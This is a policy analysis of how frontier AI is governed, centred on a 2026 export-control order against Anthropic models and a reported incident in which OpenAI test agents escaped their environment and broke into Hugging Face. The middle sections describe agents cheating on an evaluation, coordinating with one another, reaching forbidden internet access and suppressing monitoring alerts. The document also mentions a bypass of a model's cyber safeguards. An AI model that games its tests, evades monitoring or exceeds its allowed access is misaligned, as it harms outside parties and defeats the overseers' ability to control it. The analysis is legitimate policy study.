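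The administration loosened some chip controls in May 2026 by licensing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older processor, but those sales brought in less than 1 percent of the company's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The same article describes bipartisan bills that would require location tracking on advanced chips and press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. In September those bills were part of a defence bill that had stalled until after the elections.

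Enforcement is uneven too. On May 31, Commerce issued guidance that sales of high-end chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need a licence. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), FDD infers that American firms may have been making such sales for more than a year.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems.

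Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the passage in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers, including Americans.

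| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small vetted group |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence | None | None |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts approved organisations | None | About 100 organisations |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the requirement | None yet | About 100 organisations |
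| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | The public | Vetted organisations |

The order was meant to keep foreign spies from using Mythos 5 as a hacking tool. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the US National Security Agency was among the users that lost access to the model.

The worldwide shutdown depended on Anthropic's inability to sort users by nationality, a limitation it may already be removing. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the company has since updated its privacy policy to allow collection of citizenship and nationality data. If Anthropic can sort users next time, it could obey the same order by cutting off only foreigners. Export control would then be a poor remedy for a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it, because Americans would still have access.

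### What the two sides say happened

Both sides agree that the dispute began with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the matter escalated when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on an already scheduled call with the White House.

According to the government, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Officials considered the flaw serious and described the order as a last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior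 official blamed the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic's account differs on almost every point. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials asked it in their first call to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The company said the flaw was narrow and gave users only what they could get from models already on sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models of its own, two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot could all reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

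The disagreement over whether the company refused to fix a flaw may come from a single phone call. If the company responded to the 90-minute demand by asking for evidence, it did not refuse to fix the flaw, but an official who wanted the model offline that afternoon may have taken the request as a refusal. This is a guess, because neither side has released a record of the call.

The evidence about the flaw itself is better. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down, but it named the models it tested, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. However, the comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report, and a more skilled attacker might have got further with the same method. The government has published no comparable evidence. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether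 BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belongs to CAISI, the department's model-testing centre (S&P Global, 2026).

### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce attached conditions when it eased the order. Lutnick's June 26 letter exempted Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). His June 30 letter withdrew the licence requirement altogether. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments in that second letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

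Anthropic published a more detailed set the same day. It promised to:

1. give government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
2. tell officials quickly about significant misuse or ways around its safeguards, and let them test the fixes;
3. provide staff and computing power for joint research;
4. work with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

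Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often, and the company sends the blocked requests to an older model. The figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how the filter would perform against a new one.

CAISI tested the safeguards before Commerce lifted the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new versions and agreed that "they are extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covers the old version, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had considered too weak for the model to stay online. CAISI does not appear to have published its findings, so the public has only Anthropic's summary.

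These promises have much more force than the pledges in the White House accord. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and the company knows he has imposed it before. But the terms don't define a breach, and Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments bind only Anthropic, and a competitor with an equally capable model has made no such promises to Commerce.

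### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The military-intelligence rule, § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence use.

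The military-intelligence rule is an odd basis for a worldwide order, because it concerns a short list of countries that includes Russia but not Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government's concern a factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person "without precedent". Commerce could reply that a narrower order could be evaded, because a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian online. That argument depends on the disputed claim that Fable 5's safeguards would fail to stop him.

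On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had completed the interagency and public-notice process that they believe the 2018 Act requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. They asked twelve questions in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), including whether rival models had the same capability. Kessler later told the House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for an is-informed letter.

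A more basic difficulty is that a customer who uses Fable 5 may not receive an export at all. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports something by sending it out of the country or by releasing "technology" or source code to a foreigner inside it. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release happens when a foreigner's inspection of an item "reveals" the technology or source code, or when someone shares either with a foreigner in speech or writing. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

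| Possible export | Does a foreign customer receive it? | How well the law fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | No, they stay on the provider's servers | Well, but only for staff or others who can handle the weights |
| Particular answers | Yes | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as an attack tool |
| Use of the running model | Yes | Poorly, because Commerce has treated remote use of software as a service |

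The order covered use of the models as a whole, which is the weakest of the three grounds. BIS took the opposite view in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The opinions are still on its website, and cloud companies have relied on them for years.

The government's best argument is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code. If the risk of reconstruction doesn't make handing over object code a release, it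 is hard to see why the risk of distillation would make answering questions a release.

Anthropic might also have invoked the exception for published material, § 734.7, because Fable 5 was available to the public. The exception is less helpful than it sounds, because the public could use Fable 5 but not copy it, and Mythos 5 was never public. However, a court that found Fable 5 unpublished because people could not copy it might also doubt that using it "reveals" anything.

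On January 12, five months before the order, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' use of restricted items over the internet. During the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items". It is awkward for Commerce that the House thought the department lacked the power it used in June, although members were mostly thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips, and a later Congress's opinion of an older law is weak evidence of what the law means. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the bill as still in a Senate committee.

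The order had a solid legal basis only for foreign employees who could access the weights. To apply it to ordinary customers, Commerce would have needed a court to accept a new meaning of "release".

### Why no court has decided

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

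The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Justia's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* (2024) shows that Congress exempted most export-control decisions from both provisions. Anyone challenging an order is largely left to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in football.

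Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, but Lutnick's right to reimpose it gives Legion a reason to continue. No ruling appears to have followed.

Anthropic chose to negotiate and got its models back in less than three weeks, whereas in the Pentagon dispute it waited almost a month for its first court order. Negotiating was probably the better choice for a company losing sales every day, but it left Commerce's reading of the law untested in court.

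Kessler told the House that he expects more rules on frontier releases, but Commerce does not appear to have published a general rule on models since then. Relations with Anthropic have improved. In September, Lutnick said the company was "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). His remark suggests that a developer's access to its own market may depend partly on its standing with one official.

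### What defiance would cost

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent, up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. It can also bar a violator from exporting anything.

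These penalties can grow quickly for a product with millions of users. If each unlicensed foreign customer counted as one violation, the penalties for 667 customers would exceed the $200 million that the hypothetical developer in the earlier example gained by releasing its model a month early. Violations would also be easy to detect, since an official could ask someone abroad to log in. Because detection would be nearly certain and executives would risk prison, open defiance would make little sense even for a developer that expected to win in court.

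Obeying an order costs a company less than defying it, and may cost too little to deter. If Commerce had taken that developer's model offline for 18 days of its extra month, the developer would have lost $120 million at the same rate of profit and kept $80 million. The June order was fast enough to stop a danger early, but a company that expected such a short interruption might still take the risk.

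### What the order did to the voluntary review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Kessler linked the two at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers tempted to skip the review now know it. It was unclear whether OpenAI was responding to a threat when it restricted the release of GPT-5.6 in June, but Kessler's answer gives other developers less reason to doubt that a threat exists.

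But the threat does little to reward cooperation. Anthropic let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release and still received the letter. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid works because a firm that cooperates can expect gentler treatment. After what happened in June, a developer might conclude that an early review gives it little protection and that good relations with the Commerce Secretary matter more.

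The threat of an export-control order is strongest against an American company that sells access to a closed model with powerful cyber abilities, because that company can turn the model off. It is much weaker once a developer has released the weights, since nobody can recall the copies. The review is formally voluntary, but a company in Anthropic's or OpenAI's position is now less free to refuse it than that wording suggests.

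### The six answers

1. Whom does it bind, and by what act? The company named in the letter, as soon as it receives it and without its consent. Customers lose access even though the letter is not addressed to them.
2. How exact is the duty? Exact about the models and the people it covers. Commerce has published no standard for when a model is dangerous enough to receive such an order.
3. Who can see a breach? Almost anyone, for a public product, because a foreign user could simply log in. Use by foreign employees inside the company is harder to see.
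4. Who can act, and with what? Commerce can refuse a licence, impose large civil penalties and bar a company from exporting. Federal prosecutors can seek prison sentences for wilful violations.
5. How fast? Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of the letter and three days after their release.
6. Who can change or review the rule? The Commerce Secretary can impose, narrow, lift or reimpose the requirement by letter. Congress can change the law, but courts have only a limited role, and the June order ended before one could rule.

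## One incident followed through every layer: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, outside evaluators, the White House, state officials and the European Commission have since responded, so we can compare most of the layers on one set of facts.

### What happened

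OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, using software tools and running for long periods without human direction. They were not supposed to have access to the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible for the intrusion, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

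The agents were trying to cheat on the test, as *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported when the news broke. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. Many carried on for days after finding the answer they needed, because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it.

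The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the state's figures of about 700 agents and two and a half days. OpenAI says the agents reached dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had entered four accounts on other services. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though the company found no effect on its customers' data. No injuries were reported.

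OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The security team opened an incident on July 5, fixed the problems it had found and let testing resume. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know how extensively the agents were communicating.

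Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI says one of its own alerts led it to the agents on July 19. It says it connected them to Hugging Face the next day, notified the company and told the public on July 21. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, however, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. Even by OpenAI's account, its alert came eight days after the agents first got into the servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

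### What OpenAI and the evaluators did

OpenAI's management acted before any authority could have compelled it to. By July 28 it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. It also delayed some of its most advanced training runs and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls. It promised a review under its Preparedness Framework, and by mid-August it was rewriting that framework.

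But the same company had decided to keep testing in June and early July. California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If that is true, a better framework would not have been enough.

OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check what the agents had done. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models, to investigate why the models had behaved this way. The two published their report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Like other outside testers, they could not order any changes.

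Published safety findings can still reach someone with the power to act on them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

The White House accord's clause on hacking applies to future conduct, and nothing in the accord made OpenAI answer for the July intrusion. Agreements between governments did even less. California alleges in its complaint that, in separate incidents, OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. No existing international AI agreement lets an affected government compel the company to explain itself.

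### Why the incident fell below California's threshold

California concluded that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The table applies the Act's four-part definition of a "critical safety incident" to the facts.

| Part of the definition | The July intrusion | Does it apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
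| Access to, or changes or theft of, model weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported theft of weights and no reported injury | No |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt | No |
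| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | The agents got around OpenAI's controls | Arguable |

The third part of the definition shows the gap most clearly, because it requires an injury as well as a loss of control. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but breaking into a company and copying its customers' data does not meet the injury requirement. If the agents had disrupted a hospital's computers and one patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it.

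The fourth part doesn't require any injury, but the deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but not an escape from its own network, so this exception probably doesn't help the company. It is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI, because getting past a barrier is different from misleading the person who built it. The behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which would support a finding of increased risk. California's reading is defensible, but the state could have argued for a broader one.

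A duty to report would have made little difference to this disclosure. The Act allows 15 days from discovery, so a report would have been due around August 3, but OpenAI had already gone public on July 21. The duty matters more for incidents that a developer keeps quiet. OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, but the state says it can't tell because OpenAI refused to provide details.

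On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and protect against models that get around internal security. A serious incident would be conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

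This wording fits the Hugging Face intrusion well because it requires no injury and applies before a model is released. But it would not cover an agent that took over only OpenAI's own research cluster, although that could be an equally serious sign of lost control. It also requires a third party's confidential information to be at stake, so an agent that only shut down a public website might not count.

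State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill would probably have covered the intrusion. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested. It did not require that anyone had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it would have found it hard to call the incident insignificant in a filing while publicly calling it unprecedented. The New York and Illinois laws will have the same gap when they start to apply in 2027.

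### Lawsuits and state investigations

State officials turned to older laws. By August 4, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had written to OpenAI's chief executive telling the company to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter couldn't force OpenAI to hand anything over, but it had some indirect force because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it can see a lawsuit coming.

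Alabama went further on August 24, serving OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). The state is investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight violated its consumer-protection law. California served its own subpoena on September 30.

Delaware's Department of Justice then opened its own probe of OpenAI, as *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2. Delaware and California have more leverage over OpenAI than other states do because they obtained commitments from it when it restructured.

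The first lawsuit over the intrusion came on September 29, when the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on California's computer-crime law, which forbids anyone to "knowingly and without permission" access someone else's computer system or cause it to be accessed. A second law, in force since January, bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

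The new law removes one defence, but the nonprofit still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. The company will presumably answer that it didn't know what its agents were doing, which makes the ignored warnings of May and June important evidence. The nonprofit may also struggle to show that it is entitled to sue, because the computer-crime law gives a civil claim to the owners of computers or data who suffered a loss. Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it chose to work with OpenAI on the investigation and does not appear to have sued.

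California's own lawsuit, filed on November 16, avoids that difficulty because the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. Its title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that the company's testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, which supports the claim that the problem is common but doesn't show that OpenAI described its own precautions accurately.

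The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants, OpenAI's business and its nonprofit, for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a far larger sum by counting each misled customer. But the other remedies probably matter more to OpenAI. California is asking the judge to make the company change how it tests models and give up any profits from the practices the state calls unlawful. An order about testing would apply before release, when most of the other rules are weakest.

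### Washington and Brussels

The Federal Trade Commission's document demands in mid-October covered security incidents, but no federal agency appears to have done more than investigate. Prosecutors do not appear to have brought charges. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional access to a computer, which doesn't fit a company that lost control of its own test.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have used export controls either, although in June it had forced two Anthropic models offline over a flaw that had not been shown to hurt anyone. One possible reason is that the main model in the July intrusion had no customers. An export-control order could have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from it, but not the Americans who ran the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did have customers, but they used it with safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. Another possible reason is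 that officials trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic.

The European Commission began by discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, Foo reported on July 31 in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic was included because Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission's power to demand answers took effect two days later. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission then found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

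On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc relays that the investigations could open in December or as late as January, though the Commission had not confirmed the plan.

Any case would have to address the AI Act's exemption for research. OpenAI never put the main model on the market, which helps its defence. The exemption protects OpenAI less for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already supplying to customers, at least if the model was on the European market by then. The Act's safety duties applied in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, so OpenAI could object to a fine for conduct that ended before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that inadequate risk assessment had continued afterwards.

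### How long each response took

The dates below count from July 11, when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

| Date in 2026 | Days elapsed | Response | Could it compel anything? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 16 | 5 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | No |
| July 21 | 10 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | No |
| July 31 | 20 | European Commission confirms talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | No |
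| August 4 | 24 | News of the letter from fifteen attorneys general | Only indirectly, through penalties for destroying evidence |
| August 21 | 41 | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 | No |
| August 24 | 44 | Alabama's subpoena becomes public | **Yes**, evidence |
| August 26 | 46 | OpenAI and the outside evaluators publish their reports | No |
| September 29 | 80 | Six companies sign the White House accord | No |
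| September 29 | 80 | A nonprofit sues OpenAI | Only if a court rules for it |
| September 30 | 81 | California serves its subpoena | **Yes**, evidence |
| Mid-October | About 95 | Federal Trade Commission demands documents | **Yes**, evidence |
| October 14 | 95 | The Commission's formal requests become public | **Yes**, information, with fines for refusing |
| November 2 | 114 | News of Delaware's subpoena | **Yes**, evidence |
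| November 16 | 128 | California sues OpenAI | Only if a court rules for it |
| December 4 | 146 | Bloomberg reports planned EU investigations | Not yet |

The first response with legal force took more than six weeks, and authorities have so far used only their powers to demand information. By early December, no court or agency appears to have fined OpenAI over the intrusion or ordered it to change its testing. The demands for information have had some effect, though, since the public learned of the 80 incidents through California's investigation.

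The table does not show that voluntary action works better than law. OpenAI disclosed its role after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public, and it knew that regulators and courts could become involved. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been as open if Hugging Face had kept quiet. The more than 50 undisclosed incidents suggest that it might not have been, unless those incidents were minor.

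This case shows that a serious incident can fall below SB 53's threshold, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that happens or how well each layer usually works. Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because its security team could detect the agents and reconstruct what they had done. A small charity or local clinic might never have noticed the intrusion, which would then have become known only if OpenAI had found it and chosen to disclose it.

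## Why most safety work sits where enforcement is weakest

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI and the evaluators it invited did most of the technical investigation. The authorities that could compel OpenAI had used their powers only to demand information. Across the layers, the people who test models and build safeguards mostly work for developers or for bodies that can't give orders, while the officials who can act fastest have published no standard for a safe model.

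### The six answers side by side

| Layer | Who is bound | How exact | Who can see a breach | Strongest sanction | How fast | Who can change or review it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety frameworks | The developer that wrote it | Exact on procedure, loose on safety | Mainly staff | Management can stop a release, outsiders can criticise | A day, if management wants | The developer |
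| Pledges to governments | Companies that sign | Exact on documents and dates, loose on safety | Staff, and auditors under the 2026 accord | None of their own | No time limit | Any signatory can leave |
| International agreements | States | Loose | Other governments | Criticism | Years | The states |
| Standards, tests and audits | Whoever adopts them | Exact on method, loose or secret on acceptable risk | Testers, within agreed access | An unfavourable report | Days for a test, years for a standard | Standards bodies and officials |
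| Promises enforced in court | Mostly developers that made a promise | As exact as the promise | Staff, then lawyers | Damages, penalties and court orders | Usually years | Higher courts |
| American state laws | Developers above 10^26 operations | Exact on reports, while the developer sets the safety standard | State officials, staff and, from 2028, Illinois auditors | $1 million to $3 million per violation | Possibly years | Legislatures, courts and Congress |
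| EU AI Act | Companies selling models in the EU | Loose on safety, with detail in the code | The AI Office, with access to weights | Withdrawal, or a fine of 3% of turnover | Quick in an emergency, years for a fine | EU legislators and the EU's court |
| Chinese rules | Public AI services in mainland China | Exact on content, loose on catastrophic risk | The regulator, before launch | Refusal or suspension | Before launch | The regulator, with weak courts |
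| South Korean law | Developers of very large systems | Exact on size, loose on safety | The ministry | About $20,000 | No fines before 2027 | Parliament, government and courts |
| Procurement bans and the Defense Production Act | Agencies and contractors, or the developer under the Act | Exact on products, loose on what counts as a risk | The Pentagon and contractors | Loss of defence work, or prosecution under the Act | Days | Officials, courts and Congress |
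| Export-control orders | The company named | Exact on products, with no standard for danger | Almost anyone, for a public model | Large penalties and prison | Hours | The Commerce Secretary, with little court review |

Under the first four layers in the table, nobody outside the company can stop a release. Most of the detailed work on dangerous capabilities happens in two of those layers, safety frameworks and testing. The EU comes closest to combining technical staff and strong sanctions in one institution.

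### What the safety bodies can afford

CAISI, the American testing body, has little money for the work it has been given. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan. It estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the figure is close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a plan to raise CAISI's base funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, a third of the think tank's estimate.

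CAISI is also unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics worry that this could politicise the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more money and attention. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law. The law would make CAISI harder to abolish.

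Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to stop a release, but it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. That budget is about $89 million at October's exchange rate, roughly six times CAISI's funding even with the loan included. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for the institute in October.

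The EU AI Office has strong powers and about 70 people in its compliance and safety units. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But hiring has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had about 125 staff but still no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed an adviser, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

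These numbers only partly support the claim that safety work and enforcement power are in different places. The British institute has money but no enforcement power, whereas CAISI has little of either and the AI Office has both enforcement power and dozens of specialists.

This comparison lacks the size of developers' safety teams and the number of evaluations each body completes in a year, both of which a full test would need. Developers' budgets give only a rough idea of the difference in scale. If a company spent $1 billion a year on research and development and devoted 5 percent of it, an invented share, to safety, its safety budget would be $50 million, more than three times CAISI's funding.

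A count of evaluations could also mislead, because one expensive test may be worth more than ten low-budget ones that miss what a model can do or fail to catch it cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). That month it also reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

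### Expertise, speed and access

One explanation for the split is that developers hold the models and employ many of the people who understand them. The Institute for Progress says competition keeps much knowledge about frontier capabilities secret, and officials get infrequent and sanitised briefings. The federal agency that helps defend critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the company announced it. Lower federal pay makes the problem worse. The institute bases its estimates on a federal salary of $195,200 and says CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more to compete with industry.

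But drug and device makers also know more about their products than the government does, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can still keep those products off the market. Rost counts more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA has authorised, and notes that the agency can order recalls and withdraw authorisation. The law makes manufacturers produce the evidence and gives the agency staff to review it. Most of these devices do one narrow task and can't detect that someone is testing them, which limits the comparison with frontier AI. Rost also cautions that the six arrangements in the study can't show whether oversight of frontier AI is weak because the models are so capable or because the institutions are badly designed.

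Another explanation is that testing changes faster than law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. He says Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and early rules might have imposed useless work while missing the real dangers.

This is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of statutes. It is a weaker reason to withhold the power to stop a release, because legislators can give an agency that power and let it update the tests. In 2024, California's legislature passed a version of this in SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. The governor vetoed the bill, so the obstacle there was political opposition rather than slow drafting.

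Evaluators may also accept having no power in return for access. In June a British minister told the House of Lords that very few bodies besides the AI Security Institute had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their release. A company may show more to a tester that can't punish it, but it can end voluntary access at any time. The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic may have been following the White House's reported request to withhold models from British testers, but either way the institute could not compel the company to provide access.

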